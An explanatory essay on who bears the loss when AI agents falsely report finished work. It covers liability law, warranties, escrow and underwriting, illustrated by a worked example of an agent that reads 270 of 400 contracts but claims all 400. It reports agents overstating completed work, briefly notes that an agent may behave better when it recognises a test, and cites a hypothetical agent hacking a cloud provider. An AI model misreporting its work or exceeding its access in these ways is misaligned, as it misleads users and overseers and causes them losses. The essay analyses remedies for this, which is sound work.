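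An individual might have a claim under the directive. Suppose an agent copies only half of someone's family photographs to a new drive but reports that it copied them all, and the owner then erases the old drive. The owner could seek compensation for the destroyed data. The maker might reply that the report was only information, which the directive does not treat as a product. The owner would answer that the defect was in the software, which failed to copy all the files and then reported success.

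Another EU proposal, the AI Liability Directive of 2022, would have been more relevant to financial losses. It would have helped people prove fault-based claims under national law by allowing courts to order disclosure about high-risk systems and, in some cases, to presume that a company's fault had caused the AI's output. The European Commission saw no prospect of agreement, announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal, and did so later that year. European claimants with purely financial losses therefore have to rely on national law. In Germany, the general negligence provision that the Munich court used protects rights such as reputation and property, but does not usually cover purely financial loss.

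Britain has no equivalent of the new directive. Its Consumer Protection Act 1987 generally covers AI only when the AI is part of a physical product, such as a car, according to A&O Shearman. The Law Commission, which advises the government on law reform, announced in July 2025 that it would review how the law treats software.

Singapore's group considered a broader form of strict liability in a hypothetical case where a personal assistant agent hacks into a cloud provider to retrieve its user's details. Under one proposal, the developer, the agent's provider and the deployer would share liability to the victims. One of the three could pay first and then recover contributions from the others, so victims wouldn't have to wait for a technical dispute to end. If the review firm had to pay first in the worked example, the client would have its $40,000 while the companies argued over who was responsible.

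Supporters in the group thought this would compensate victims quickly and encourage better safeguards. Critics feared that companies would avoid useful markets and that careful developers would pay as much as careless ones. The second criticism is weaker for false completions, because a careful developer should cause fewer of them and so face fewer claims. Possible compromises included a financial cap and limits on how far along the chain liability could extend. IMDA did not recommend a rule, and its paper has no legal force.

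### Statutes aimed at excuses and false bills

California's AB 316, a law in force since 1 January 2026, bars a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI from arguing in its defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. In the worked example, this would apply to the developer, the vendor and the firm.

AB 316 removes an excuse without creating a new duty to compensate. Defendants can still dispute causation and foreseeability or argue that someone else was partly at fault. The vendor could still say that it owed the client no duty, or that the firm should have checked the log. The law would have defeated Air Canada's suggestion that its chatbot was responsible for itself, but it would not help the client overcome the limits on recovering pure economic loss.

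The US False Claims Act is much closer to a penalty for false completion. It applies when someone knowingly submits a false claim for payment to the federal government or causes someone else to submit one. "Knowingly" covers actual knowledge, deliberate ignorance, and reckless disregard of the truth. The government does not have to prove intent to defraud, but ordinary carelessness is not enough. The falsehood must also be material to the government's decision to pay, a requirement the Supreme Court described as demanding in *Universal Health Services v. Escobar* (2016).

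Suppose the client were a federal agency and the firm billed it $2,000 for 400 contracts when it could honestly have billed only $1,350 for 270. The government can recover three times its damages plus a penalty for each false claim, and the minimum penalty in 2025 was about $14,300. Even if the unread contracts contained nothing important and the agency lost only the $650 overpayment, the firm would owe at least about $16,250. The false bill would lose the firm money on average if the chance of being caught and found liable exceeded about 4%.

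The rule on deliberate ignorance also means a firm gains less by not testing its agent. If it knows the agent often overstates what it has done, it cannot safely avoid looking at the log. However, in *SuperValu* (2023), the Supreme Court focused on what defendants actually believed, so a firm that honestly trusted its agent might escape liability. A vendor that knew about the problem could be liable for causing the false bill, even though it never dealt with the agency.

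The Act lets private whistleblowers sue for the government and keep part of the recovery, usually between 15% and 30%. An engineer at the vendor who had seen the agent's test results would have a financial reason to report them. A federal judge in Florida ruled in 2024 that the Constitution does not permit these suits, and that ruling went to appeal. The Act does not help a private client, which has to prove its own loss and usually cannot recover three times that amount.

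### When a consumer pays by card

Consumers sometimes have a simpler remedy through their card issuer. Bramwell (2026), in *Can You Get Your Money Back*, calls the protections for mistakes by AI agents "murky". US law distinguishes payments the customer did not authorise from payments for something that never arrived.

Federal law limits a credit-card holder's liability for unauthorised use to $50. The limit does not clearly cover the earlier example of an agent that buys a shirt after the shopper told it only to look. The shopper gave the agent access to the card, so the card company may argue that the agent had authority to use it.

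A false completion fits better under the rules on billing errors, which include charges for services that the seller did not deliver as agreed. Suppose a consumer pays an agent's vendor $200 to cancel ten subscriptions, and the agent cancels six but reports cancelling all ten. The consumer can dispute the charge in writing within 60 days after the card company sends the first statement showing it. The 60 days run even if the consumer has not yet discovered the false report.

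The dispute might recover some of the $200, but not normally the months of payments for the other four subscriptions. Debit-card holders have less protection, because the federal error rules for electronic transfers focus on unauthorised or incorrect transfers and do not generally cover a seller's poor performance. Neither set of rules would help the client with 400 contracts, because that client is a business.

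### Who could recover the $40,000

The client's best claim is against the review firm, for breaking its promise to have every contract read. Unless the firm has capped its liability, the client should recover the $40,000 and part of the fee it paid.

| Claim | Main difficulty | Likely recovery of the $40,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Client against firm, in contract | Any cap in the firm's terms | All, or up to the cap |
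| Client against vendor, in negligence | No contract and purely financial loss | Probably nothing |
| Client against developer, in negligence | Same, and a general-purpose model | Almost certainly nothing |
| Client against vendor or developer, EU product liability | A business with purely financial loss | Nothing |
| Firm against vendor, in contract or negligence | Disclaimers, exclusions and the cap | $0 to $6,000 |
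| Firm against vendor, for fraud | Proof of knowledge or recklessness | Possibly all |

These results depend on the courts upholding the vendor's terms. Some countries restrict unfair exclusions. Singapore and England, for example, require certain clauses to be reasonable. A small firm that had no chance to negotiate would have a better argument under those laws than a large company with its own lawyers.

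The client's negligence claim against the vendor matters most if the firm is insolvent or owes only its $2,000 fee. The client would then need to recover $38,000 or more from someone else, and this claim is one of its weakest.

Evidence of earlier complaints could make the biggest difference to the firm's claim. Suppose another customer had sent the vendor a log showing the same mismatch between files opened and files reported, and the vendor had kept selling the agent for long reviews without a check. The firm could use that complaint to argue that the vendor was reckless, which might expose the vendor to the full $40,000. The vendor would need similar evidence about the developer to pass the loss on, because a complaint sent only to the vendor would not show that the developer knew about the problem.

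## Acceptance tests and warranties, from outsourcing to AI agents

A lawsuit can shift a loss only after it has happened, and the injured party must first pay to sue. Companies that buy large software systems or outsource whole operations try to catch defective work earlier. Their contracts set tests that the work must pass before acceptance and remedies for defects that appear later, but standard AI terms offer little of either.

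### How outsourcing contracts handle defective work

Acceptance testing starts with a specification that describes the finished work precisely enough to test. The UK Government's *Model Services Contract Guidance* (2025), for example, describes a contract under which the supplier must produce a testing strategy within 20 days of signing, a plan at least 20 days before each test, and detailed test scripts at least 10 days before. The supplier usually runs the tests, but officials may watch, read the records and audit the testing. A milestone is not complete until the supplier has produced every deliverable, including acceptable test results.

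The customer then has a fixed number of days to accept or reject the work. Morgan Lewis' *Acceptance Requirements in Service Agreements* (2021) lists points to settle, such as whether the customer needs a reason to reject and how long the vendor has to fix a fault. The parties must also decide whether silence or use of the work counts as acceptance. If use counts, a review firm that forwards the agent's summary to its client on the first day may have accepted it before anyone counted the files.

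Acceptance often triggers payment and starts the warranty period, so a buyer who signs too early can pay for unfinished work and lose warranty time. In a teaching case from the University of Toronto's *Managing Risk During Contract Management* (2025), a department signed an installation and testing report at the vendor's request and paid in full while one critical module was still being produced. The vendor treated the system as accepted and started the warranty, including on the module that had not been installed.

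The British guidance advises officials to give a service an "authority to proceed" and never to "accept" it. The service can then start, but the supplier still bears the risk that it doesn't meet the specification. Under a testing schedule on Contracts Finder, a British government site for public contracts, the supplier remains "solely responsible" for a suitable design even after the customer has certified a milestone. A firm using an agent could similarly pay for a report without agreeing that the work is complete.

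The warranty covers defects that appear after acceptance. VITA's *IT warranties*, part of the purchasing manual of Virginia's state IT agency, puts the usual period at twelve months, though some warranties last only three. Under its sample clause, the supplier corrects any fault free of charge if the customer reports it in time. If the supplier doesn't correct the fault within 30 days, the customer may hire someone else and bill the supplier.

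The Federal Acquisition Regulation's *Warranty of Services* (2001), a standard clause for US government contracts, applies even if acceptance would otherwise be conclusive. The government can have the work redone for free or take a price reduction. One Transport for London contract goes further by keeping the contractor liable for latent defects after certification, subject to any time limits and caps.

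Contracts for continuing services may also include *service credits*, which are automatic price reductions for missing an agreed standard. The Crown Commercial Service's *Call-Off Schedule 14 (Performance Levels)*, written for British public buyers, lists cases in which credits are not the buyer's only remedy, including when a failure forces the buyer to compensate a third party. A similar exception would help the review firm, whose loss is compensation to its client.

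The remaining remedies are damages and termination. Harvey, Parks and colleagues (2025) write in *Technology and Outsourcing 2025* that repair and damages are the typical remedies for breach of warranty in US outsourcing, and that material or persistent breach is among the grounds for ending a contract.

Each step assumes that the customer can check something:

| Step | What the customer must be able to do | In the contract review |
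|---|---|---|
| Specification | Describe a finished job in testable terms | Easy: "read all 400 contracts in full" |
| Acceptance test | See a failure within days | Easy with the log, very hard from the summary |
| Warranty period | Find the defect before the period ends | Depends on when a missed deadline causes trouble |
| Reperformance | Still benefit from corrected work | Only until the deadline for giving notice |
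| Service credits | Measure performance on every job | Requires the log for every job |
| Damages | Prove the breach and the loss | The log proves the breach, and the supplier's bill the loss |
| Termination | Show that the failure was serious or repeated | May require checking earlier jobs |

These assumptions suit ordinary software better than AI agents' work because people often discover software faults by using it. If a payroll system skips 130 employees, they complain on payday, but no such complaint follows when an agent's summary omits 130 contracts.

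Checking a sample helps only if the firm samples the right thing. Rereading 10 of the 400 contracts at random gives it a 2.5% chance of picking the one with the missed clause, while looking up the same 10 in the log gives it a 98% chance of finding at least one that the agent never opened.

The firm could also test the agent before buying it, but a short trial proves little. An agent that overclaims on 5% of jobs has a 36% chance of completing 20 trial jobs without an overclaim. The firm would need 59 jobs without an overclaim to be 95% confident that the true rate was below 5%. Even then, the vendor could later switch models, or the agent could have behaved better because it recognised the test. The contract should therefore require a new trial after each change of model, and the firm should occasionally mix files with known answers into ordinary jobs.

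### What a 90-day warranty would pay

Suppose the firm gives its client a 90-day warranty, with reperformance as the only remedy. The client discovers the missed clause on day 60, so its claim is in time. The firm must have the other 130 contracts read, work for which it would charge $650. The review may find other clauses whose deadlines have not passed, but the $40,000 is already lost and the client bears all of it. If the firm also owes damages up to its $2,000 fee, the client still bears $38,000.

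The warranty's length also limits its value. If the contracts' notice deadlines fell evenly through the year, only about a quarter would fall within 90 days of the report. A client would typically discover a missed deadline too late even to have the work redone.

A similar warranty from the vendor to the firm would do almost nothing to encourage honest reporting. If the agent skips the last 130 contracts and reports a full review, the vendor saves about $13 in computing and has to spend it later only if someone finds out. That $13 is far below the $2,000 penalty calculated earlier.

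### When a supplier's false promise escaped the cap

Customers have occasionally won far more than repairs. In 2000 the broadcaster BSkyB hired the IT company EDS to build a system to manage its customer accounts, for about £48 million. EDS had said the system could go live in nine months and be complete in 18. Relations broke down in 2002, and BSkyB finished the system itself in 2006.

BSkyB accused EDS of fraud over its staffing, costs, timetable, technology and methods. In January 2010 the High Court upheld only the claim about the timetable. According to SCL's *BSkyB v EDS* (2010), a review by two barristers, EDS had not worked out what the launch required, in what order, or how many people it would need. Joe Galloway, who ran the relevant part of EDS, had simply offered the date the customer wanted. The judge found that he was at least reckless, "not caring whether what he said was right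 or wrong", as quoted in Pinsent Masons' *BSkyB v EDS*.

The contract capped liability at £30 million, but not for fraud. CMS's *Sow the wind reap the whirlwind* says that damages for fraud cover every loss the deception directly caused, even those nobody could reasonably have foreseen. Pinsent Masons (2010) reports how the case ended.

| Item | Amount |
|---|---|
| Contract price | About £48 million |
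| Liability cap | £30 million |
| BSkyB's cost of building the system | About £265 million |
| BSkyB's claim at the start of the trial | About £709 million |
| Interim payment, February 2010 | £270 million |
| Full settlement, June 2010, with costs and interest | £318 million |

BSkyB also proved that EDS had broken the contract by managing and staffing the project badly, but SCL explains that the cap still applied to that claim. One manager's dishonesty therefore accounted for most of the £318 million. The judge held that a customer should not be able to use a negligence claim to avoid a cap it had agreed to.

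The fraud in this case was a promise made to win the contract, whereas an agent's false report comes after the sale. The closest equivalent would be a salesperson telling the review firm, without test results to support the claim, that the agent reads every file. The firm should keep a written record of such statements, because they could matter more than the agent's report if the firm later tries to overcome the liability cap.

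Few customers could afford the litigation that BSkyB won. In a second judgment, Ramsey (2010), in *BSkyB Limited v HP Enterprise Services UK Limited*, put BSkyB's legal and expert costs at about £49 million, slightly more than the original price of the system, and awarded BSkyB 85% of those costs. A firm with $40,000 at stake needs a claim that does not depend on proving what someone at the vendor knew.

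### A refund for invented sources

Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations recovered money more easily. In December 2024 it hired Deloitte, for about A$440,000, to review the IT system that automates penalties for welfare recipients. Deloitte's final report was dated 4 July 2025. Seven weeks later a journalist asked the department about errors that an academic had found in the report. The errors included citations to two works by a legal scholar, who confirmed that neither existed. Fortune (2025) identifies the academic as Chris Rudge of Sydney University and adds that the report contained an invented quotation from a court judgment.

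In letters released by the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (2025), officials wrote that they had approved AI tools for analysing computer code. Deloitte had also used generative AI to format citations and summarise a legal case, and it acknowledged that this had probably contributed to the errors in its report. The department demanded back the final instalment of A$97,587.11, mainly because that payment depended on a report that met professional standards. Deloitte corrected the report but stood by its findings. It repaid the money, according to CFO Dive.

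The refund was about 22% of the contract price. It matched the last instalment, so it did not measure what the errors had cost the department. But tying a payment to a quality standard let the department demand a specific sum without having to sue or prove that anyone had lied.

The errors were also unusually easy to find and prove. Deloitte's report was public, so any expert could look up its sources for free and see that some did not exist. By contrast, only the review firm and its client would see a summary of 400 private contracts, and leaving some of them unread would not produce an invented source that someone could notice.

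### Reputation and who pays for overruns

Deloitte had a reputation to protect, which may have made it more willing to pay. In *Reputation Effects and the Limits of Contracting*, Banerjee and Duflo (2000) studied how reputation affects who bears a loss, using data they collected on 230 projects by 125 Indian custom software companies. Such projects often cost more than planned, and each side can blame the other, so the contract alone offers limited protection.

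These companies could choose between two kinds of contract, as Olken (2008) explains in *Firms and Contracts Lecture 1*. The software company pays for overruns under a fixed-price contract, while the customer pays for all hours worked, including overruns, under a time-and-materials contract. Software companies prefer time-and-materials contracts, partly because a customer who pays a fixed price can make unreasonable demands. In Banerjee and Duflo's model, customers agree to a time-and-materials contract only if they trust the company.

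The evidence broadly fitted the model. Younger companies tended to work at fixed prices and pay a larger share of overruns, while companies working for a repeat customer tended to pay a smaller share. Reputation was related to both the original contract and what the parties paid after renegotiating it, even after Banerjee and Duflo controlled for differences between projects, clients and companies. But age and repeat business are only indirect signs of reputation, and customers may have stayed with these companies for other reasons.

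If agents follow the same pattern, new vendors will have to offer warranties to win customers, and well-known ones will be able to refuse. Customers of the well-known vendors would then depend on reputation, which works less well here than it did for software projects because a false completion may never be discovered, whereas an overrun shows up on a bill or as a delay. In a model by the economist Jean Tirole that Olken also describes, buyers only sometimes learn that a seller has supplied bad work. If they learn of it too rarely, sellers who would otherwise protect their reputation have no reason to supply good work.

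A vendor can also change the model underlying an AI agent without changing the product's name, so the customer may be relying on a different model's track record.

### Promising correct work or a true report

A vendor could give the firm two different promises about the same job. A *work warranty* might promise that the summary lists every renewal clause in the 400 contracts. A *report warranty* would promise that the agent's account of what it did matches the log. The difference shows in what breaches each one:

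| What happens | Breaks work warranty? | Breaks report warranty? |
|---|---|---|
| Agent reads all 400 but misunderstands the clause | Yes | No |
| Agent opens 270 and admits it; the clause is in the rest | Yes | No |
| Agent opens 270 and claims 400; the clause is in the rest | Yes | Yes |
| Agent opens 270 and claims 400; the rest contain no renewal clauses | No | Yes |

The report warranty is much cheaper to check because it requires counting the files in the log instead of paying $2,000 for a second reading. This works only for statements that can be checked against a log, so the warranty should cover "I read all 400 contracts in full" but not "I considered each clause carefully".

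The work warranty also exposes a careful vendor to more claims, because an agent can read everything, report truthfully and still miss an important clause. If each job contained one important clause and such an agent missed it as often as the fully informed agents in Smyth and colleagues' tests did, the vendor would breach a work warranty on about 17 of every 100 jobs and a report warranty on none.

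A careless vendor would breach the report warranty often, but the automatic log check described earlier would prevent most breaches. According to Morgan Lewis, customers increasingly want measurable standards for AI work, while vendors avoid guaranteeing particular outcomes. A report warranty could satisfy both customers and vendors because it sets a measurable standard without promising that the agent will find every clause.

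Whether a work warranty encourages honesty depends on the remedy. If the vendor must pay for the customer's losses, it gains from admitting a gap, because the customer can then read the missing contracts in time to avoid losses. If the vendor only has to redo the work, admitting the gap can prompt a claim that the customer might never have made. Under a report warranty, the vendor always avoids a breach by admitting the gap. This warranty also covers false reports that caused no harm, so a customer can discover that an agent is unreliable before losing any money.

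However, a report warranty gives the vendor no reason to finish the job. An agent that opened only ten contracts and said so would comply fully. The firm should therefore pay for each contract read and add a modest work warranty, under which the vendor redoes defective work for free. The vendor should owe larger payments only for false reports, which it can prevent more cheaply.

### A draft report warranty

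The vendor's promise to the firm might read as follows:

| Element | Draft in plain words |
|---|---|
| Promise | Every statement in the report about which files the agent read and which steps it completed is true. The report lists every file that the agent did not read in full. |
| Records | The vendor keeps a complete log, including the logs of any subagents, where the agent cannot change it. The firm receives a copy with the report. If part of the log is missing, the steps it should record count as not done. |
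| Duration | The promise lasts 12 months from delivery. The firm must report a mismatch within 30 days of finding it. |
| Payment | The vendor reads the missing files within three working days and refunds the $500 fee. It also pays for losses that a true report would have prevented, up to $6,000. |
| Exclusions | The vendor does not pay for files it never received, files that the report lists as unreadable, or mistakes about what a clause means. If the firm did not compare the report with the log within ten days, the vendor owes the reading and the refund but not the further losses. |

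The draft requires the agent to list the files it did not read because otherwise a report could omit them and still comply. It specifies files read "in full" because an agent can open a file and read only one line. If records are missing, the vendor loses the dispute, since it controls the records and might otherwise benefit from their absence. The twelve-month period is long enough for every contract that renews annually to reach its next deadline.

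The last exclusion gives the firm a reason to check, and the firm can do so without trusting the report. If the firm in the worked example had counted the files, it would have found the gap within ten days, and the vendor would have read the missing contracts. The $6,000 would matter mainly if the vendor didn't read them in time or if the log itself was wrong. But if the firm never counted the files, it would recover only $500, and the vendor would read the missing contracts late. Under this draft, the vendor still pays little of a loss that has already happened.

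The refund would make an honest report more profitable than a false one, though, if the firm also paid for partial work. Suppose it paid $337.50 for an honest report of 270 contracts. A false report would bring in $162.50 more but risk the full $500. Honest reports would then earn more on average if the firm caught at least a third of false ones, which it could do by checking one log in three, as long as the logs were reliable. If partial work earned nothing, the refund would remove the incentive to lie only if the firm caught every false report.

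The vendor gives this warranty to the firm, so the client cannot enforce it. The client could ask the firm for the same promise and for a count of the files in the log.

### What a warranty reveals about the vendor

Warranties can also help buyers choose between vendors. The economists Michael Spence, in 1977, and Sanford Grossman, in 1981, analysed how a warranty can signal quality. Reliable sellers can afford better warranties because they expect to pay for fewer failures. In Grossman's version, buyers can prove failures cheaply and assume the worst of any seller without a warranty. The best sellers offer one first, then the next best follow to avoid being mistaken for worse sellers, and so on down the market.

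Suppose a vendor offers $2,000 for every false report that a customer proves, and buyers will pay $100 more per job for an agent with this warranty. Compare a careful vendor, whose agent falsely reports completion on 2.5% of jobs, with a careless one whose agent does so on 36%:

| False reports that customers prove | Careful vendor's cost per job | Careless vendor's cost per job |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | $2.50 | $36 |
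| 25% | $12.50 | $180 |
| 100% | $50 | $720 |

If customers prove a quarter of false reports, only the careful vendor gains from offering the warranty, so buyers can treat the offer as evidence that a vendor is careful. If they prove only 5%, both vendors gain, and buyers can no longer use the warranty to tell them apart. Access to logs therefore makes claims easier to prove and the warranty better evidence of care.

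A warranty can also fail as a signal when the vendor does not expect to pay. A start-up close to bankruptcy can promise $2,000 per false report as easily as a sound company can, and any vendor can make filing a claim so tedious that customers give up. Other vendors may offer a generous warranty in good faith because they have never measured how often their agents' reports are false. A buyer should therefore ask for the vendor's test results and claims record, and check whether an insurer backs the warranty.

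A single fault in a popular model could lead thousands of customers to claim at once. This gives the large developers a good reason to avoid warranties, apart from the poor product quality that Grossman's argument might suggest when they disclaim accuracy. A report warranty reduces the risk of simultaneous claims but does not remove it.

If vendors offered report warranties, they would have a reason to pay more for honest models. If a quarter of false reports were proved false, the vendor in the table would save $167.50 per job by switching from a model with the 36% rate to one with the 2.5% rate, more than four times the $40 it pays the developer. But a vendor whose software already compares every report with the log could catch most of these false reports without changing models. It would pay extra mainly for honesty about matters the log cannot settle, such as whether the agent was unsure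 what a clause meant.

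## Escrow and collateral, from freelance platforms to AI agents

A customer with a warranty usually has to ask the vendor for a refund. Under escrow, the vendor has not yet been paid, so a customer who finds a fault in time can withhold payment. Freelance marketplaces use escrow between strangers who cannot easily sue each other, and AI companies are now adapting it for agents.

### How freelance platforms hold and release money

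On Upwork, a client with a fixed-price job deposits money before the work starts. The deposit can cover the whole contract or only its first stage, called a milestone, and must be at least $5, according to Upwork's *What happens to the money I deposit for future milestone payments?* Once the freelancer submits the work, the client has 14 days to approve it or ask for changes. If the client doesn't respond, Upwork treats the work as approved and pays the freelancer automatically when the 14 days end, according to its *Review and pay for fixed-price contracts and milestones*. If the client asks for changes, a new 14-day period starts when the freelancer resubmits. The client can also release only part of the money, though the freelancer can dispute this.

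Fiverr gives clients less time. It marks most orders complete three days after delivery if the client does nothing. The client can extend the review more than once, by up to five days each time.

Freelancer.com has two opposite rules for when a buyer goes silent. Under its *User Agreement* (2025), the buyer's money normally stays locked until the buyer releases it or a dispute ends in the seller's favour. If neither side gives instructions and the buyer does not log in for about six months, the money returns to the buyer. But if either side lives in California, which regulates these payments as escrow, and the buyer does not respond to the seller's request for payment, the seller receives the money 14 days after making it.

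Outside California, Freelancer.com states that it does not run an escrow service for these payments. It can mix users' money with its own and spend it on general business purposes, and users it owes money to are unsecured creditors. If the company failed, a client might lose a $2,000 deposit without having approved the work.

According to *Freelancer Fees and Charges*, Freelancer.com also requires sellers to have at least $20 in their accounts before they bid, and it can demand more from sellers it considers risky. This balance resembles collateral, but it secures the fees sellers owe the platform and does not cover buyers' losses.

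### What happens in a dispute

A client who finds a problem after Upwork has released the money can still ask for help within 30 days of the payment. Upwork's disputes team compares the agreement with what the freelancer delivered and makes a non-binding recommendation. The team does not consider subjective complaints about quality or quantity, so a complaint that the contract summary seemed careless would probably fail. An agreement to read 400 contracts and a log showing that only 270 were read would be much better evidence.

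If the recommendation does not settle the dispute, either side has seven days to seek binding arbitration from Brief, an independent company. The two sides usually split the fee, and Upwork pays part of it on contracts above $20,000. If neither side pays, money still in escrow returns to the client, but money already released stays with the freelancer. A client who discovers a fault after releasing payment therefore has to pay toward arbitration and may still not recover the money.

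The arbitration fee can exceed the amount in dispute. Sandeep K (2020), a freelancer, wrote in a forum post that arbitrating a $119 dispute would cost each side a non-refundable $291. Upwork now tells the parties the price when it offers them arbitration.

Freelancer.com charges an arbitration fee of 5% or $5, whichever is greater, and returns it to the winner. On a $2,000 milestone, the fee would be $100. If one side moves a dispute to arbitration, the other side loses unless it agrees to pay within four days. Freelancer.com's *Dispute Resolution Service* covers only money that the buyer has not yet released.

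On Fiverr, a client who wants to cancel a completed order must contact customer support. Fiverr's *How order disputes work for clients* explains that staff presume a completed order is valid and examine requests more carefully as time passes. They can still cancel an order with clear evidence of missing requirements, a mismatch with the offer or a breach of Fiverr's terms, which prohibit a "false or empty delivery". Clients of its managed Pro service can request a refund within 14 days of completion, but receive it as credit for future orders.

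Suppose the client in the worked example had hired the review firm through one of these platforms and found the missed clause on day 60:

| Platform | If the client stays silent | Last chance to contest the payment | Position on day 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upwork | Firm receives the money on day 14 | 30 days after payment | Too late since day 44 |
| Fiverr | Order completes on day 3 | No fixed deadline | Possible with clear evidence |
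| Freelancer.com | Money stays locked unless the firm starts a dispute | Before release | Possible if the money is still locked |
| Freelancer.com, California users | Firm receives the money 14 days after asking | Before release | Too late |

The platforms' help pages and terms don't include figures on how many clients dispute completed work or how many win, so readers can't tell from them how often freelancers report unfinished work as done.

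On Upwork's hourly jobs, the freelancer keeps a Work Diary of screenshots, notes and activity levels, and Upwork pays for the hours that meet its rules. The client can dispute the previous week's hours only until Friday. Like an agent's log, the diary can show that someone was working without showing that the job is finished.

### Who answers for AI work on the platforms

The platforms' rules on AI assume that a person is responsible for the work. Eurofound's *Upwork rolls out AI agent and updates its global ToS* reports that Upwork lets freelancers use generative AI but forbids them to pass off its output as their own original work, particularly if the client has prohibited AI. Fiverr encourages AI use that supports a freelancer's skill and effort rather than replacing them. Its *Community Standards* also require freelancers to customise the work for each order.

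Upwork introduced trial terms in July 2026 that let invited users connect AI agents to their accounts, according to ConductAtlas' *Upwork Privacy Policy*. The agents can draft proposals and messages, but only the user can move money or finalise a contract. The user is responsible for everything the agent does and must make sure its messages carry an AI disclosure label. A freelancer who submitted an agent's false report under these terms could not easily blame the agent.

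### A 14-day window in the worked example

Suppose the client puts the firm's $2,000 fee into escrow under Upwork's rules. On day 0 the firm submits its summary and states that it has read all 400 contracts. The client sees nothing wrong and does not respond, so the platform pays the firm on day 14. The client can contest the payment until day 44, but the missed clause is not discovered until day 60. The client loses $42,000, as it would have without escrow.

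A client who approved the work immediately would have even less time, because the 30 days would start with the payment and end on day 30.

If the client instead asks for the log and counts the files on day 10, it can request changes, and the firm must have the other 130 contracts read before it can collect its $2,000. The firm would very likely find the clause while the client could still give notice. Escrow gives the firm a strong reason to finish the job quickly, but only after someone has noticed the unread contracts.

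Clients who wait for something to go wrong will rarely discover the problem in time. If the contracts' notice deadlines were spread evenly through the year, only about 4% would fall within 14 days of the report, and 12% within 44 days. Even a client who discovered the problem in time could recover at most the $2,000 in escrow.

Automatic payment can also make an honest report less profitable than a false one. A firm that admits to 130 unread contracts will probably have to do more work or accept $1,350, while one that claims a full reading collects $2,000 if the client stays silent. As with the refund in the draft warranty, honesty is more profitable on average only if the client catches at least a third of false reports, but here the client must catch them before the deadline. Clients who check logs might plausibly do so, but those who find out only when a renewal is missed are unlikely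 to.

### How the Agentic Risk Standard works

In April 2026, Hua and colleagues published the Agentic Risk Standard, a set of open-source rules for paying AI agents. The team includes researchers at Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Columbia University, and staff of t54.ai and Virtuals, which work on agent payments and commerce. The standard combines the fee escrow used by freelance platforms with a second set of protections for jobs in which an agent handles the customer's own money.

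Their main example is a currency exchange. A user called Andy wants his assistant agent to have another agent, the provider, change $10 from US to Canadian dollars. The transaction has seven steps:

1. The assistant offers a fee of $0.50, the provider asks for $2, and they agree on $2. Both sign terms that define success, the checking procedure and the deadlines for claims and disputes. Software turns the signed terms into a short code that every later step must quote, so neither side can substitute a different version.
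2. The assistant places the $2 fee in escrow.
3. The provider asks an *underwriter*, a company that takes on a risk for a price, to cover the $10. The underwriter asks for a premium of $0.20 from Andy and $1 in collateral from the provider.
4. Andy pays the premium, and the provider locks up the $1. If either refuses, the job can continue only if Andy signs a statement that he accepts the whole risk.
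5. The assistant approves the release of the $10, together with either Andy or the underwriter.
6. The provider exchanges the money through a bank and submits the receipt.
7. An evaluator compares the receipt with the agreement. If the exchange succeeded, the provider receives its fee and gets its collateral back. If it failed, Andy's $2 fee returns to him, and he can claim the lost money up to the limit of his cover.

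If the whole $10 disappeared and the cover applied, Andy would lose only the $0.20 premium. The provider's collateral would supply $1 of his compensation and the underwriter would pay the other $9. But a dishonest provider that kept the $10 would forfeit only $1 in collateral and a $2 fee. The collateral is too small to deter theft, so the underwriter in this example is relying on theft being rare.

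A contract review would use only the fee escrow, because the underwriting steps do not apply to "fee-only" jobs. In the worked example, the standard would protect the client's $2,000 or the firm's $500, but nobody would cover the $40,000.

### What the premium and collateral depend on

Hua and colleagues leave underwriters free to set their own prices, but they propose a simple formula for their simulation. Let M be the money at risk and p the true chance of a covered failure. The underwriter's estimate of p is

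p̂ = p(1 − fn) + (1 − p)fp

Here fn is the rate at which the underwriter mistakes bad jobs for good ones, and fp is the rate at which it mistakes good jobs for bad ones. The provider must then pledge collateral of

D = σM, where σ = 1 / (1 + e^(−s(p̂ − m)))

The fraction σ rises from near zero for safe jobs towards one for risky jobs. It equals one half when the estimated risk is m, and s determines how sharply it rises around that point. The user's premium is

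Π = p̂(1 − σ)M(1 + λ)

The premium starts as the estimated chance of failure multiplied by the money that the collateral does not cover. The *loading*, λ, adds a charge for the underwriter's costs, reserves and profit. A loading of 1 doubles the premium. Andy's terms would fit the formula if the underwriter estimated a 2.2% chance of failure and added no loading.

The formula isn't limited to money that an agent handles directly. Suppose an underwriter used it to cover the $40,000 loss in the worked example, with m at 20% and s at 10, both values from the simulation. As before, assume one false report in ten leads to such a loss.

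| Agent | Jobs with a false report | Chance of a $40,000 loss | Collateral | Premium without loading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careless | 36% | 3.6% | $6,499 | $1,206 |
| Careful | 2.5% | 0.25% | $4,874 | $88 |

The customer pays the premium, so it would save more than $1,100 per job on it by choosing the careful vendor. That would give vendors a strong reason to look for honest models. This incentive depends on the underwriter being able to tell the agents apart, and Hua and colleagues themselves think estimating risk will be harder than moving the money.

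### What happened in the simulation

Hua and colleagues tested these rules on 5,000 simulated jobs. They made up how the users and providers behaved, so the results show how the model works and cannot predict a real market. The average job put about $112 at risk and had a 15% chance of failure. The chance that a provider would post collateral fell from 90% when the amount required was negligible to 10% when it equalled the money at risk. When a provider refused, the user went ahead without cover half the time and cancelled the job otherwise.

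Raising the loading from 0 to 1 reduced the share of jobs with cover from 44.6% to 12.6%. Underwriting cut users' losses by 61% at zero loading but by only 24% at a loading of 1. However, the underwriter was insolvent at zero loading, with a final balance of −$1,412. Its balance was positive at every loading of 0.1 or more and peaked at $9,431 with a loading of 0.6.

Hua and colleagues conclude that an underwriter has to charge more than its expected losses. That conclusion is sensible, but the insolvency is weak evidence for it. Without that extra charge, and with perfect estimates, the formula sets premiums equal to expected payouts, so the underwriter should break even on average. A shortfall worth about 13 average jobs out of 5,000 may be bad luck. Reserves would also have helped the underwriter survive it.

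The reductions in users' losses also leave out the premiums users paid. At zero loading, users as a group pay the underwriter about as much as it pays them, so most of their net gain comes from the providers' collateral.

Mistaken estimates did much more damage. When the underwriter mistook every bad job for a good one, it charged low premiums, which raised adoption to 82%, and its balance fell to −$67,483. With estimates this poor, users' measured losses fell by as much as 91%, but only because the simulation let an insolvent underwriter keep paying claims. An underwriter of contract reviews could make a similar mistake if it set its prices months before the first missed renewals produced any claims.

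The simulation has two further limits when applied to false completions. It reveals the true outcome of every job, so no false report goes undiscovered. It also fixes each provider's chance of failure in advance, so collateral cannot make anyone more careful or honest. Across the loadings, failures fell by 12% to 23%, largely because the collateral requirement stopped some risky jobs from going ahead.

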